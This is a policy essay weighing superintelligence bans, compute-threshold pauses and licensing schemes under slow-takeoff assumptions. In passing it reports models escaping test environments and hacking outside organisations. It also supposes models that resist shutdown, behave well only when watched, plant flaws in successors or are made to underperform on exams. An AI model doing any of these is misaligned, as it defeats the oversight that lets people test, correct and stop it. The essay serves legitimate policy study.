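Supporters of a ban can argue that more time doesn't guarantee a solution to the problem of control, since researchers might fail for 25 years just as they might fail for two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the American bill, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His objection to the gamble applies as much in 2050 as in 2030. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, also argues for a ban without appealing to speed. The government's AI Security Institute tests models only when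 companies agree, and according to the commentary it could not defend Britain against a system that nobody can control.

Supporters can add that gradual progress makes it hard to choose when to stop. Each model is slightly better than the last, each company fears losing customers if it stops alone, and there may never be a day when somebody decides to build a superintelligence. With a ban in place, a company that wants to go on must convince parliament to change the law, so people who want to stop no longer have to convince parliament every time.

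Opponents of a ban can reply that 25 years gives people a long time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. People might find that control is easier than ControlAI thinks, or that it becomes hopeless at a particular point, and they could stop there. A parliament that bans superintelligence in 2027 has to guess where that point is, and a wrong guess could mean decades of lost medical research. Casar himself told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

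Sanders unintentionally helps the opponents when he warns of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors after Chernobyl and improved the safety rules, so the comparison supports the bill's system of approvals better than its permanent ban. Casar's complaint that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments also supports approvals, because other industries have safety rules but very few have a permanent ban on their most advanced product.

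The two sides disagree partly about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Miotti says that developers sometimes discover a model's abilities a year after they finish testing it. If software efficiency doubles every month, software is about 4,000 times as efficient by then. If it doubles every six months, software is four times as efficient, and if it doubles every two years, only about 1.4 times. A slow pace therefore makes testing far more useful. But tests on weak systems may still mislead, because a system that can't yet get away with disobedience has a good reason to obey.

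They also disagree about whether anybody would act on what they learned. Sobel wrote in September of "an early warning shot" and added that we may not get many more. If progress is slow, we probably will get more, so the opponents are right on this point. But the opponents also assume that governments will stop companies partway, and governments need legal power to do that. Parliament could pass a ban now, treat it as the stopping point, and move that point as evidence comes in. This would answer most of the opponents' objections, since companies could keep building and studying weaker systems.

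The slow version therefore still supports the ban, but for a different reason. The usual reason is that the first superintelligence could defeat us all. In the slow version, the reason is that nobody can control superintelligence, and many uncontrolled systems could gradually take over so much work and so many decisions that people can no longer take them back. This reason is weaker, because the danger is less certain and the warnings are better, but extinction or permanent loss of control would still be bad enough to justify caution.

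The permanence of the ban is harder to defend. The American sponsors call theirs permanent, and the British draft contains no condition that would end the ban. If the reason for a ban is that nobody can control a superintelligence, that reason disappears once somebody can. In a fast takeover, a parliament might refuse to believe any claim of control, because it could test the claim only once. If progress is slow, researchers can test a control method on successively stronger systems and build up evidence.

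A company that found a method of controlling superintelligence would get little credit for it under ControlAI's draft. When a court decides whether a company was reckless, it has to consider any extra precautions the company took, except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one. This rule makes sense if control is impossible or if people get only one attempt at it. Otherwise it would discourage some of the research that could make the ban unnecessary.

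Opponents of a ban who want their own country to win the race assume that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Trump, for example, told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that assumption is false, a country that bans superintelligence may lose exports and some military strength, but it will not lose everything. Rejecting the takeover premises therefore weakens the best-known argument against a ban as well as the best-known argument for one.

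### What the definitions cover

Some of the definitions work less well without a takeover. The American one combines a test of ability with a test of power. If no system can ever overpower everybody, hardly any will be able to "disempower humanity", so the test of power will apply to few systems. These could include an AI that can overthrow the US government, or one that can kill everyone without gaining any power itself. The test of ability would work as before, because a system can exceed people in most fields after either 25 years of slow progress or two years of fast progress.

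ControlAI's draft tests only for power over British institutions, which takes much less than power over the world. Criminals already use software to circumvent the police. A hacking system that could shut down police communications during a terrorist attack might meet the definition, even if it couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing a decent essay. The draft doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, and it could apply to systems that few people would call superintelligent.

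Two hypothetical systems show how much a ban's coverage depends on its wording. One beats people in most fields but only answers questions and never acts on its own. The other is weaker than people in most fields, but every ministry, bank and power company relies on it.

| Definition | Superhuman model that only answers questions | Weaker model that runs everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Covered | Covered only if it matches people across a broad range |
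| Sanders and Casar, as introduced | Covered | Probably not covered |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| Kill-switch amendment | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The American definition covers the question-answering model because it doesn't mention autonomy. By contrast, Congress Docket summarises the definition in an earlier Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, as including long-term autonomous operation. Leaving autonomy out is probably wise, because programmers can fairly easily turn a model that answers questions into an agent by writing software that passes its answers on as commands. The person who made ChaosGPT did something like this with GPT-4. But a company might want to sell a model that only answers questions, such as one that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor but can't treat them, and the American bill would forbid it.

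ControlAI's draft is less clear about the same model. It counts a precursor skill only if a system can exercise it without meaningful human direction, but its definition of superintelligence has no such limit. A prosecutor could argue that the draft covers a model that would let a hostile group plan an attack the army couldn't stop. The defence would reply that the group has that capability and the model doesn't.

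If there is no takeover, the model that runs everywhere is the more worrying case, because people would then lose control mainly by gradually coming to depend on AI. Under the American definition, each copy is too weak to count as a superintelligence. Under ControlAI's definition, officials who let a model make their decisions might be giving it the ability to "displace" the government, but it would gain that ability one office at a time. Nobody would have known that they were deploying a superintelligence, and the draft makes deployment a crime only when it is intentional. The risk of gradually losing control is still a reason for the ban, but its definitions were written with a takeover in mind and are poorly suited to covering that risk.

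Even the clearest test would be difficult to apply. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. The sponsors don't say in their summaries whether an AI has to beat an average person or the best expert in each field. Computers have beaten the average person at many written tests for years, so a court that used the average person as the standard might decide that superintelligence already exists.

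### AI that improves AI

A ban on AI that improves AI needs little explanation if an intelligence explosion is possible. If we assume there won't be one, the ban needs another purpose, and there are a couple of candidates.

A ban on AI that improves AI could protect other limits, such as those on training compute. Even if r is 0.7, an initial burst of progress could make software eight times as efficient in a little over four months. A company that had to stay below 10^25 operations could then train a model about as good as one that needed 8 × 10^25 before. Under the House bill, officials would adjust the threshold once a year, which could be much too late.

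The ban could also help people keep understanding the AI they build. If AI systems choose the experiments, design the models and write the code, fewer researchers will know why a model behaves as it does. A misaligned system could put a flaw into its successor, on purpose or by accident, and the flaw might go unnoticed for several generations. This danger grows gradually and doesn't require AI progress to accelerate.

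Neither purpose justifies ControlAI's original condition, "No AIs improving AIs". A researcher who reviews each new design can catch flaws and report large gains in efficiency to the regulator, even if an AI wrote the code. The condition would need to allow AI to help with research while a person stayed responsible for it.

ControlAI's draft is already close to this. It forbids automated research only when the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer who asks an AI to write a function, reads the result and adds it to the training code would break no law under the draft.

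Anthropic's situation is harder to judge, because its AI systems already do about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. An engineer who sets a goal, lets an agent choose and run the experiments, and then reads the report has probably not approved each material stage. If she worked in London, she could face life imprisonment for work that is becoming routine at AI companies. OpenAI's researchers still choose the goals and check the results, but they might face the same penalty if their systems choose the methods.

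Companies might avoid the offence too easily. ControlAI says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count for precursor skills, but it doesn't repeat this for automated research. There, the draft requires only that a person specify or approve the work in advance, so a company might comply by having an employee approve everything without reading it.

The draft also covers more than the most powerful models. ControlAI defines an AI system as one that adapts in ways its developers haven't fully specified, which includes spam filters. Someone who let an agent design and test better filters would be automating AI research as the draft defines it, though a court might acquit them because the research also has to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Safety researchers would have less protection. Agents that test models overnight, or design better ways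 of correcting a model's behaviour, are doing what the draft expressly lists as AI research, and intended benefits are no defence to a charge of facilitating superintelligence. If progress is slow, such research is one of the main ways people could learn to control AI, so forbidding it would be a serious drawback.

Casar describes the American rule in terms of what an AI can do, while ControlAI's draft concerns what people do with it. A model that is good at programming can write programs that train other models, so it already has some "capacity" to develop AI, even when a florist is using it to build a website. If the department banned every model with that capacity, it would ban today's best coding assistants. A ban on using them for unsupervised AI research would still let the florist build the website. The rule on deceiving humans has the same problem, because any chatbot that can bluff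 at poker can deceive a human.

### Breakouts and unbounded systems

In 2024 Miotti's example of a breakout was o1, which took control of a machine but never left the server. By September 2026 he and the American sponsors had much stronger examples. Sanders's office justified the bill with incidents at three companies, which MeriTalk describes. OpenAI acknowledged that the models that compromised Hugging Face had also accessed four other services. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments set up by outside firms and got into the real systems of three organisations. At Meta, a model hacked another company after a mistake in the test settings gave it internet access. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the bills in both countries to fears of this kind of escape.

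These incidents are a good reason for rules about breakouts, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion or a single winner. Of ControlAI's four conditions, the one on breakouts depends least on a fast takeover, and its purpose stays the same without one.

ControlAI's wording is "No AIs *capable* of breaking out", but whether a model can break out depends on its environment as well as the model. Meta's model didn't have to defeat any security measures, because somebody had left its environment open. A weak model could escape from a badly configured test, while a strong one might stay inside a computer with no network connection. If a single escape proves that a model is too capable to exist, the companies would presumably have to delete some of their best models. A rule that made companies responsible for containment, with inspections and penalties for failures, would address the incidents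 more directly.

Neither bill appears to have a general ban on breakouts. The closest provision in ControlAI's draft covers the precursor skill of cyberattack, the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems without human direction. Companies would have to take precautions, such as filtering the training data, against any meaningful increase in that skill. This would make breakouts less likely, but it could also hold back AI that finds security holes for engineers to repair, since breaking out and finding holes take nearly the same skill. The American sponsors want their department to supervise the removal of two abilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing the ability to resist a shutdown seems to have almost no downside, because no customer needs it.

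The condition against unbounded AIs doesn't depend on an explosion either, because developers are bad at predicting what their models can do, however fast AI improves. But the condition is very strict. Requiring a reliable limit on a model's abilities before training makes sense if people might not survive the first surprise, but if they can survive most surprises, testing the model after training and before release is usually enough. The exceptions are models that could do great harm if thieves copied them before the tests were over, for example by helping to design a virus. A reader who rejects the takeover premises might therefore redesign the condition, keeping the strict rule for training on dangerous biology and accepting ordinary testing for the rest.

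ControlAI moved some way in this direction in its British draft, which asks for precautions against improvement in a short list of skills rather than a limit on everything a model can do. The home secretary would have to explain to parliament which threats each precaution addresses, show that the precautions restrict no more than necessary, and review this explanation at least every six months. The burden on a company would also have to be proportionate to the risk. These provisions are sensible if people can correct their mistakes, but they are a little inconsistent with a superintelligence offence that has no end date.

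### Plan A's narrower rule

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 essay by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others, proposes an alternative to a flat ban. It would forbid runaway intelligence explosions but let AI keep improving under supervision. According to Axios, it calls for "carefully reasoned interventions" and for time to solve problems including loss of control, governments making policy too slowly, and the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries.

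Their rule depends more than ControlAI's on the claim that an intelligence explosion is possible. If an explosion can't happen, a ban on explosions never applies to anyone. The supervision would remain, and the problems they list would still justify it, but a government could get the same result from an ordinary licensing system. ControlAI's ban on automated research would still restrict companies every day even if no explosion were possible, and that restriction would need a justification.

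This dependence isn't necessarily a weakness. If r turns out to be below 1, Plan A will have forbidden something that was never going to happen, and companies will have lost little beyond what they spent on supervision. If ControlAI is wrong about the explosion, companies may have given up years of useful automated research. Someone who thinks an explosion has a one-in-five chance could reasonably prefer Plan A because it would sacrifice less if no explosion occurred. ControlAI would reply that supervised progress still leads to superintelligence, only later, and that Plan A would let companies reach it without a proven method of control if supervision failed.

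The narrower rule is also harder to enforce, because officials would have to recognise an explosion early. Suppose software first doubles in efficiency after one month. If r is 1.3, it is eight times as efficient after about two and a half months, and progress is accelerating. If r is 0.7, it takes a little over four months, and progress is already slowing. An inspector could distinguish the two by whether the second doubling took 26 days or 41, but only if she could measure software progress to within a few weeks. Current estimates are far less precise, so she would probably have to order a halt in both cases and learn afterwards whether she had stopped an explosion.

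## The pause on large training runs

Officials can enforce a ban on superintelligence, or on an intelligence explosion, only if they can recognise one. PauseAI's central demand avoids much of this difficulty because it limits the size of training runs, which a company can calculate before starting one. But the size of a training run doesn't reliably predict how dangerous the model will be.

### PauseAI's conditions

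In its proposal of October 2024, PauseAI counts a general AI system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learned in training.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.
- People expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Governments would allow a company to train such a system only if somebody could guarantee its safety. Much smaller training runs would also need approval from the proposed international agency. PauseAI suggests that this requirement could start at one billion parameters, a thousandth of the threshold for the safety guarantee.

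The conditions cover different models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (fragment of a word) the model reads. A model that uses 10^12 parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. But many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so they need little computation to train for their size. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them at a time, and read 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this rule, a third of PauseAI's limit, although V3 outperforms the original GPT-4 on most tests.

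PauseAI added the capability condition to catch small models that are dangerous. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that better data, algorithms or ways of running a model can make a small model dangerous. The group also admits that a cap on capability is tricky, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

By February 2025, according to a copy of that version of its proposal, PauseAI had stopped using GPT-4 as the standard and was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the same limits on parameters and FLOP but changed the capability condition to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which GPT-4 had scored about 86%. A score is easier to check than a general impression of a model's ability, but somebody still has to forecast it before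 training. A company could also make its model do badly on the exam. The exam also covers subjects such as law and history, which a model doesn't need to know well to be good at breaking into computers.

### The American pause and other limits

The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill has the same limit of 10^25 operations but no conditions on parameters or exam scores. The Standard reports that it counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a company couldn't escape by changing the kind of arithmetic its chips do. During the pause, companies would not be allowed to train, modify or fine-tune any system above the limit, or to deploy one they had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adjusts a finished model.)

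Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Under the pause, people could keep using the model, but OpenAI could not retrain it. If somebody found a trick that made it explain how to build a weapon, engineers could filter its answers but could not train it to refuse. The ban on retraining needs an exception for repairs, whatever one believes about takeover.

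Other proposals set different compute thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets its moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and a lower "danger threshold" at 10^21 FLOP. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, uses 10^26 FLOP. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill would have the energy secretary set up a programme to test AI systems.

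| Proposal | Limit | Above the limit | Time for 10,000 leading chips of 2023 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 | No training | about 28 hours |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | No training without guaranteed safety | about 12 days |
| House bill | 10^25, adjusted yearly | No training until a department and its rules exist | about 12 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Government testing | about 116 days |

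ControlAI wants licences as well as bans. In its briefing for British lawmakers, it proposes a three-tier licensing system for developing and deploying models above "critical compute thresholds". A regulator would make sure models were safe before, during and after development.

### What the limit covers now

When PauseAI adopted its limit of 10^25 FLOP, the largest training runs were close to that size. By mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, companies had trained more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which is 50 times PauseAI's limit. PauseAI based its limit on GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company that repeated that training today would exceed the limit.

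The demand has therefore become much stricter, though its computing-power threshold has not changed. In 2023 it would have stopped companies from going further. Now it would limit their new models to a small fraction of the computing power they have already used for training, while existing models stayed in use. PauseAI's capability condition now extends the demand beyond the largest systems, since by late 2026 many chatbots that nobody considers especially powerful would probably score above 86% on MMLU.

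A low limit on training runs still makes sense as a safety margin. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* defines a pause as an international ban on creating a superintelligent AI. If one failure could be fatal and nobody knows how large a training run would produce a superintelligence, governments should set the limit far below the best estimate. A reader who rejects the takeover premises needs a smaller margin.

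Software progress has the opposite effect, weakening a fixed limit every year. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 produces a model about as good as one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023. So a company training at PauseAI's limit could now build a model much better than GPT-4, though probably not as good as the best models on the market.

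### Does training compute track danger?

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute justified limiting compute by saying that most researchers agreed that the amount of computation in a training run was "currently" a good proxy for a model's power. This is still roughly true of models that companies train in the same year with similar methods. Compute is also the only one of PauseAI's measures that an official could check against electricity use and the number of chips.

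How well size works as a proxy for danger depends on which harm people fear. If they fear that a model will have an ability nobody predicted, size is a reasonable guide, because surprises are most likely in models larger than any trained before. But that argument supports a limit near the size of the largest existing model, rather than a fiftieth of it, because people already have years of experience with models trained with 10^25 FLOP.

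A model's size is a poor guide to its potential for misuse. A criminal doesn't need the best model to write fraudulent emails, and one trained years ago may be enough. A small model trained on biological data might help someone design a virus more than a large chatbot would. PauseAI deliberately leaves narrow systems out of its proposed pause. It acknowledges that a powerful enough narrow model might develop general abilities, and gives the example of an image generator that can draw a picture of working computer code. But a model that is good only at designing viruses would not need general abilities to be dangerous, and PauseAI's conditions might never apply to it.

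The number of copies of a model running at once also matters. Suppose a company trains a model at exactly 10^25 FLOP on ten thousand chips, then runs it on the same chips. If the model uses 10^11 parameters for each token, producing a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. The chips could produce 50 million tokens a second at full speed and perhaps a tenth of that in practice, which is enough for 100,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The company would have broken no rule on training, but 100,000 agents running nonstop with access to bank accounts could do more damage than one very capable model that only answers questions.

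Keep the Future Human, a set of proposals for preventing superintelligence, proposes global limits on the computing power used to run models as well as to train them. One idea is a chip that stops after a certain amount of work unless its owner gets new permission, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding permission. Another is a limit on how fast a model can run. These measures suit a world of many ordinary agents better than a training limit does, but they would also make chatbots slower or more expensive for everyone.

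If the takeover premises are false, the limit should rise to the level of the largest models that people already know well, and officials should adjust it as methods improve. Exceeding it should trigger an inspection rather than an automatic halt. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty of this kind. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, its security and the company's management, and a network of government institutes could pause the project if the risk was unacceptable. Misuse and swarms of agents would need separate rules.

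Someone who believes in a fast takeover would reasonably prefer the old limit, because they think the auditors might discover the danger too late.

### When to pause

In the autumn of 2023, people debating a pause in AI development on the Effective Altruism Forum came to distinguish several kinds. In a simple pause, everyone stops for a set time, as the open letter asked. In a surgical pause, developers continue until AI is nearly dangerous and stop then, when they have the most useful models to study. In a regulatory pause, they stop until the government has rules in place.

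PauseAI's demand doesn't fit any of these well. PauseAI says its pause has no set length and should last until there is broad consensus that we know how to build frontier models safely. The House bill is clearly a regulatory pause.

An intelligence explosion would make a surgical pause very hard to time, because a government that waits for the right moment could easily miss it. This is a good reason to stop early. PauseAI makes a similar argument, citing Stuart Russell's advice to plan for the earliest possible date when a deadline is uncertain.

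Without an intelligence explosion, that earliest deadline is probably years later, and Russell's advice also supports a later pause. A surgical pause becomes easier in one way, because officials have time to notice that a model is getting dangerous. But there may be no single dangerous moment to wait for, so governments would probably have to decide in advance which test results would trigger a halt. For example, they might stop a project whose model gave untrained people real help with making a virus. A company that paused by itself could stop only for as long as its lead lasted, which might be a few months.

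PauseAI has another reason to start now that doesn't depend on how fast an AI takeover would be. Campaigners may need many years to persuade politicians and get a treaty, and the longer people wait, the more money companies will have for lobbying against one. This is a good argument for starting negotiations now and for building the means to enforce a halt, but a weaker one for halting now.

Of the proposed pauses, the regulatory pause has the strongest case if AI improves only as fast as it has in the past few years. It is meant to give slow institutions time to catch up, which they would need even at that pace. A simple six-month pause makes sense mostly as a short version of the regulatory pause.

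### When the pause would end

Barten and Meindertsma's 2023 condition for ending the pause is that a model must not risk either an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover. If neither can happen, the condition is met from the start and the pause lapses, even if the reader is very worried about job losses, propaganda or biological weapons.

PauseAI's later condition doesn't mention an intelligence explosion. The pause ends when people know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI asks for a guarantee of safety in the proposal itself, but elsewhere for a "broad consensus" or "provably safe AI". A proof of safety is much harder to get than a consensus, and none exists for aircraft or medicines.

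The amount of testing a system needs depends on the safety standard it must meet. If it passes 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its testers can be about 95% confident that it seriously fails less than once in a thousand uses. For the same confidence that it does so less than once in a million uses, it must pass three million. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system isn't behaving well only because it detects that it is being tested. Even then, no number of tests can guarantee that it will never seriously fail.

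If people couldn't survive a single failure, a failure rate of one in a thousand would be far too high, and they might reasonably demand a proof of safety or refuse to go on. If they can repair most failures, they can choose an acceptable rate, test for it, and set a lower one for systems with access to weapons or power stations. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, comes close to a usable standard. It would require a company to show, by verifiable criteria, that a critical system was safe before developing it, as companies in other high-risk industries do. Regulators wouldn't have to show that the system was dangerous.

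The nearly impossible standard also weakens PauseAI's reply to Nick Bostrom, a critic who worries that people could become so afraid of AI that they never develop it, and so lose its help against other dangers. PauseAI says it can prevent this by stating clearly when development should resume. But its condition for resuming is that people can build provably safe AI, which it concedes may never be possible.

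Democratic control depends more on the advantage claim. PauseAI argues for it on the grounds that a superintelligence is "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". The April 2026 version of its proposal adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, if they objected to its values or to its owner's instructions. The veto is a fair safeguard if the owner would otherwise rule the world.

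If the system would only make its owner rich and influential, the veto is harder to defend. A group of countries might use it to keep a competitor's better product off the market, and countries don't normally get a vote on one another's computer systems. The owner's citizens would still need protection, for instance from a government that used the system to watch them, but national laws and courts could protect them without a worldwide halt on training. Both halves of PauseAI's exit condition are therefore still justified, but they need to be redesigned.

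The House bill's condition for ending the pause contains neither premise and stands unchanged, but it has a different weakness. According to Scripps News, the pause would last until the new department was "fully staffed" and had written its safety rules. Few government departments are fully staffed, so a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving a few jobs empty. A president who liked AI could fill the jobs quickly and approve very lenient rules. The early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, asked only that the regulator be "up and running" with clear rules and a way of reviewing models, which is less exact but probably more workable.

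Governments could also halt large training runs for a fixed period and set up a body to decide, during that time, what companies would have to show before they resumed. This would give the pause a definite end without requiring today's politicians to define safety for systems that nobody has built. The companies would probably lobby the new body hard throughout the pause.

### The overhang objection

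The best-known technical objection to a pause is that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom PauseAI quotes, bases this argument on the falling price of computing power. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power available for a given price doubled every two and a half years. If this continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Companies could use all of this improvement as soon as the pause ended, and Belrose thinks this might cause a fast takeoff. The unused improvement is called a hardware overhang.

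PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern, though it believes there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It answers that it also wants to pause the relevant hardware improvements, and that nobody should end the pause until they know how to build safe AI, including on the better chips. The second answer doesn't help if the pause ends before people know how to do that.

The leap in computation after a ten-year pause would be less alarming than it sounds. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Grok 4 took about 25 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 28 months earlier. At that pace, computation grows sixteenfold in about two years. Ten years of better chips would allow roughly the same growth without any increase in spending.

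Better software could allow a much larger jump after a pause than better hardware. If researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year, each operation would be worth about 59,000 times as much after ten years. They probably couldn't keep up that rate if a pause stopped them from testing their ideas on large models, but even a small part of that gain would exceed the gain from hardware. Companies would also keep buying chips to run their existing models, so they would have more chips for training when the pause ended. PauseAI's limits on hardware improvement wouldn't prevent that.

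Part of the objection to a pause assumes very fast progress. A leap to larger models requires only money and chips, not self-improving AI. But the fear that this leap would turn into a fast takeoff usually rests on the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. Without one, AI would improve suddenly, then return to its normal pace of progress once the stored improvement ran out. A critic who dismisses an intelligence explosion as science fiction can't consistently argue that a pause is dangerous because it would cause one.

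But anyone who accepts the automation claim should take the overhang seriously, even if they reject the explosion claim. Suppose that AI systems can do all AI research by the time the pause ends, and that on the old chips they would need six months to double the efficiency of their software. With 16 times as much computing power, and λ at 1, they would need about 11 days. Even if r is only 0.7, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, software would improve a thousandfold in about 20 months, compared with about 27 years on the old chips.

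The objection to a pause that needs the fewest assumptions is that people could miss warnings from intermediate models. People normally use each generation of models before the next one arrives, and they learn from its failures. After a long pause, a company could skip several generations and deploy a model unlike anything people had used before.

Governments could deal with an overhang by ending the pause gradually. If they doubled the limit every six months, companies would use up a sixteenfold overhang in two years and a 256-fold overhang in four. Belrose's own scenario assumes that somebody lifts the pause "all at once". A commenter on *New report*, a post about another proposed treaty, agreed that a very rapid takeoff after a 30-year halt would be bad, but said that people who could choose the speed could still choose to go slowly later. He acknowledged that the situation might have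 changed by then.

A pause is more likely to end suddenly if it collapses than if governments plan its end. If a country left the treaty in a crisis, or a new government repealed the law in its first week, nobody could raise the limit in steps. The overhang objection therefore applies mostly to a long pause that governments may not be able to maintain, and has little force against a pause of one or two years while a department writes its rules.

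### Licences for training

ControlAI has already argued for its licences without the takeover argument. It tells British lawmakers that a regulator would let the country benefit from practical AI while reducing the risks of uncontrolled superintelligence. Its American briefing proposes almost the same regulator and the same tiers of licences, but says the licences would make sure models posed no risk "to the American public or national security", and also discusses product safety. ControlAI presumably changed the wording because it expected American politicians to prefer it, but the licences can still be justified on these grounds.

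Licences suit slow progress better than a halt does, because the regulator can refuse one project, allow another, and change its mind as it learns. The House bill would create a similar licensing scheme after the pause. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call. Scripps News reports that companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and that regulators could enter their buildings, examine their systems and speak to their staff.

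PauseAI's approval of training runs is also a licence, and its purpose is sensible. Critics say that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make AI safe, and PauseAI answers that the agency could approve particular runs so that researchers could study larger systems. But the suggested starting point of one billion parameters is too low. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight leading chips of 2023 could do in about nine days at full speed. Many university departments could afford that. An international agency that had to approve every such student project would have little time for the companies, and the approvals would add very little safety. The starting point should be much higher, and national regulators should handle ordinary cases.

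A licence is useful only if officials can find people who train models without one. PauseAI's plan for finding them is in *Building the Pause Button*, which volunteers started at a research programme in 2025. *Building the Pause Button* points out that very few companies can make the equipment for advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs about $200 million and can be switched off remotely. TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. OpenAI needed 25,000 chips at about $10,000 each to train GPT-4, and a purchase of about $250 million is hard to hide.

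The team wants governments to do five things:

- design firmware, the software built into a chip, that makes the chip stop after a certain amount of work unless its owner has a licence;
- force chip designers to install it;
- set up one authority to issue the licences and hold the cryptographic keys;
- find out where all the existing AI chips are;
- pay for research on chips that resist tampering or destroy themselves.

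This plan doesn't require a fast takeover, and governments could use it to enforce a limit at any level. But it would give a single authority the power to stop most of the world's AI. The more that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on AI, the more harm someone could do by stealing or misusing the keys. People who mainly fear concentrated power might prefer several authorities, none of which could shut everything down alone.

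### Limits on algorithms and hardware

PauseAI would consider limits on publishing algorithms and improving hardware because it expects training to become cheap. It thinks companies, or even individuals, might eventually train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on an ordinary computer. Officials could not inspect every home computer the way they can inspect data centres.

Some arithmetic shows how soon this could happen. Suppose that the first dangerous model costs $1 billion to train, that chips give twice as much computing for the money every two and a half years, and that software improves threefold a year. The years until somebody could train the same model for $4,000 would then be:

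| Governments stop | Fall in cost each year | Years until it costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about fourfold | about 9 |
| Improvements in hardware | threefold | about 11 |
| Improvements in algorithms | about 1.3-fold | about 45 |
| Both | none | never |

These rates may not last, and a halt on large training runs would probably slow software progress too. Still, stopping hardware progress alone would delay cheap training by only about two years, at great expense to everyone who uses computers. Stopping algorithmic progress would have a far larger effect, but PauseAI admits that this would be harder to enforce, because chips are easier to trace than software.

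*Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a paper on tracking chips, raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small for governments to control. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about extinction, sets a very low limit. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it applies to clusters with the computing power of 16 leading chips of 2023, a level MIRI chose to prevent superintelligence while leaving out most household computers. Sixteen such chips would need about 20 years at full speed to reach PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A limit that low would stop many small experiments, so it would partly be a limit on algorithms too.

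PauseAI would go beyond monitoring. Its *Implementing a Pause internationally* says that governments would have to tighten the rules as chips improved, and that at some point they should stop hardware from becoming more capable. The proposal mentions circuit printing, chip design, and new kinds of machine such as quantum computers.

The demand to freeze hardware progress depends very heavily on the advantage claim. It makes sense if one person in a bedroom could build an AI that conquers the world. If no single system can do that, the person in the bedroom has a dangerous tool, but everyone else has better tools running on much larger computers. The remaining fear is that a terrorist would use cheap AI to design a virus. Governments could address that by controlling biological data and the companies that make DNA to order, without halting improvements to the computers used for weather forecasting.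 Without the takeover premises, the hardware freeze is no longer justified, though governments would still have reason to track large collections of chips.

It is harder to say whether the limits on publishing algorithms depend on a fast takeover. PauseAI wants them to reduce the risk of "a sudden capability jump", which could happen without an intelligence explosion. A new algorithm can make every existing model better in a week, and companies that already own large clusters can use it at once. But officials would have to recognise dangerous algorithms before anyone published them. PauseAI's main example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper mostly about translating between languages, and officials would almost certainly have allowed its publication.

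A publication ban also doesn't stop anyone from using an algorithm in secret. The largest companies would keep their own discoveries but stop learning from others', while universities, smaller companies and outside safety researchers would learn less. If r is below 1 and nobody can take over the world, that concentration of knowledge could do more harm than the algorithms would.

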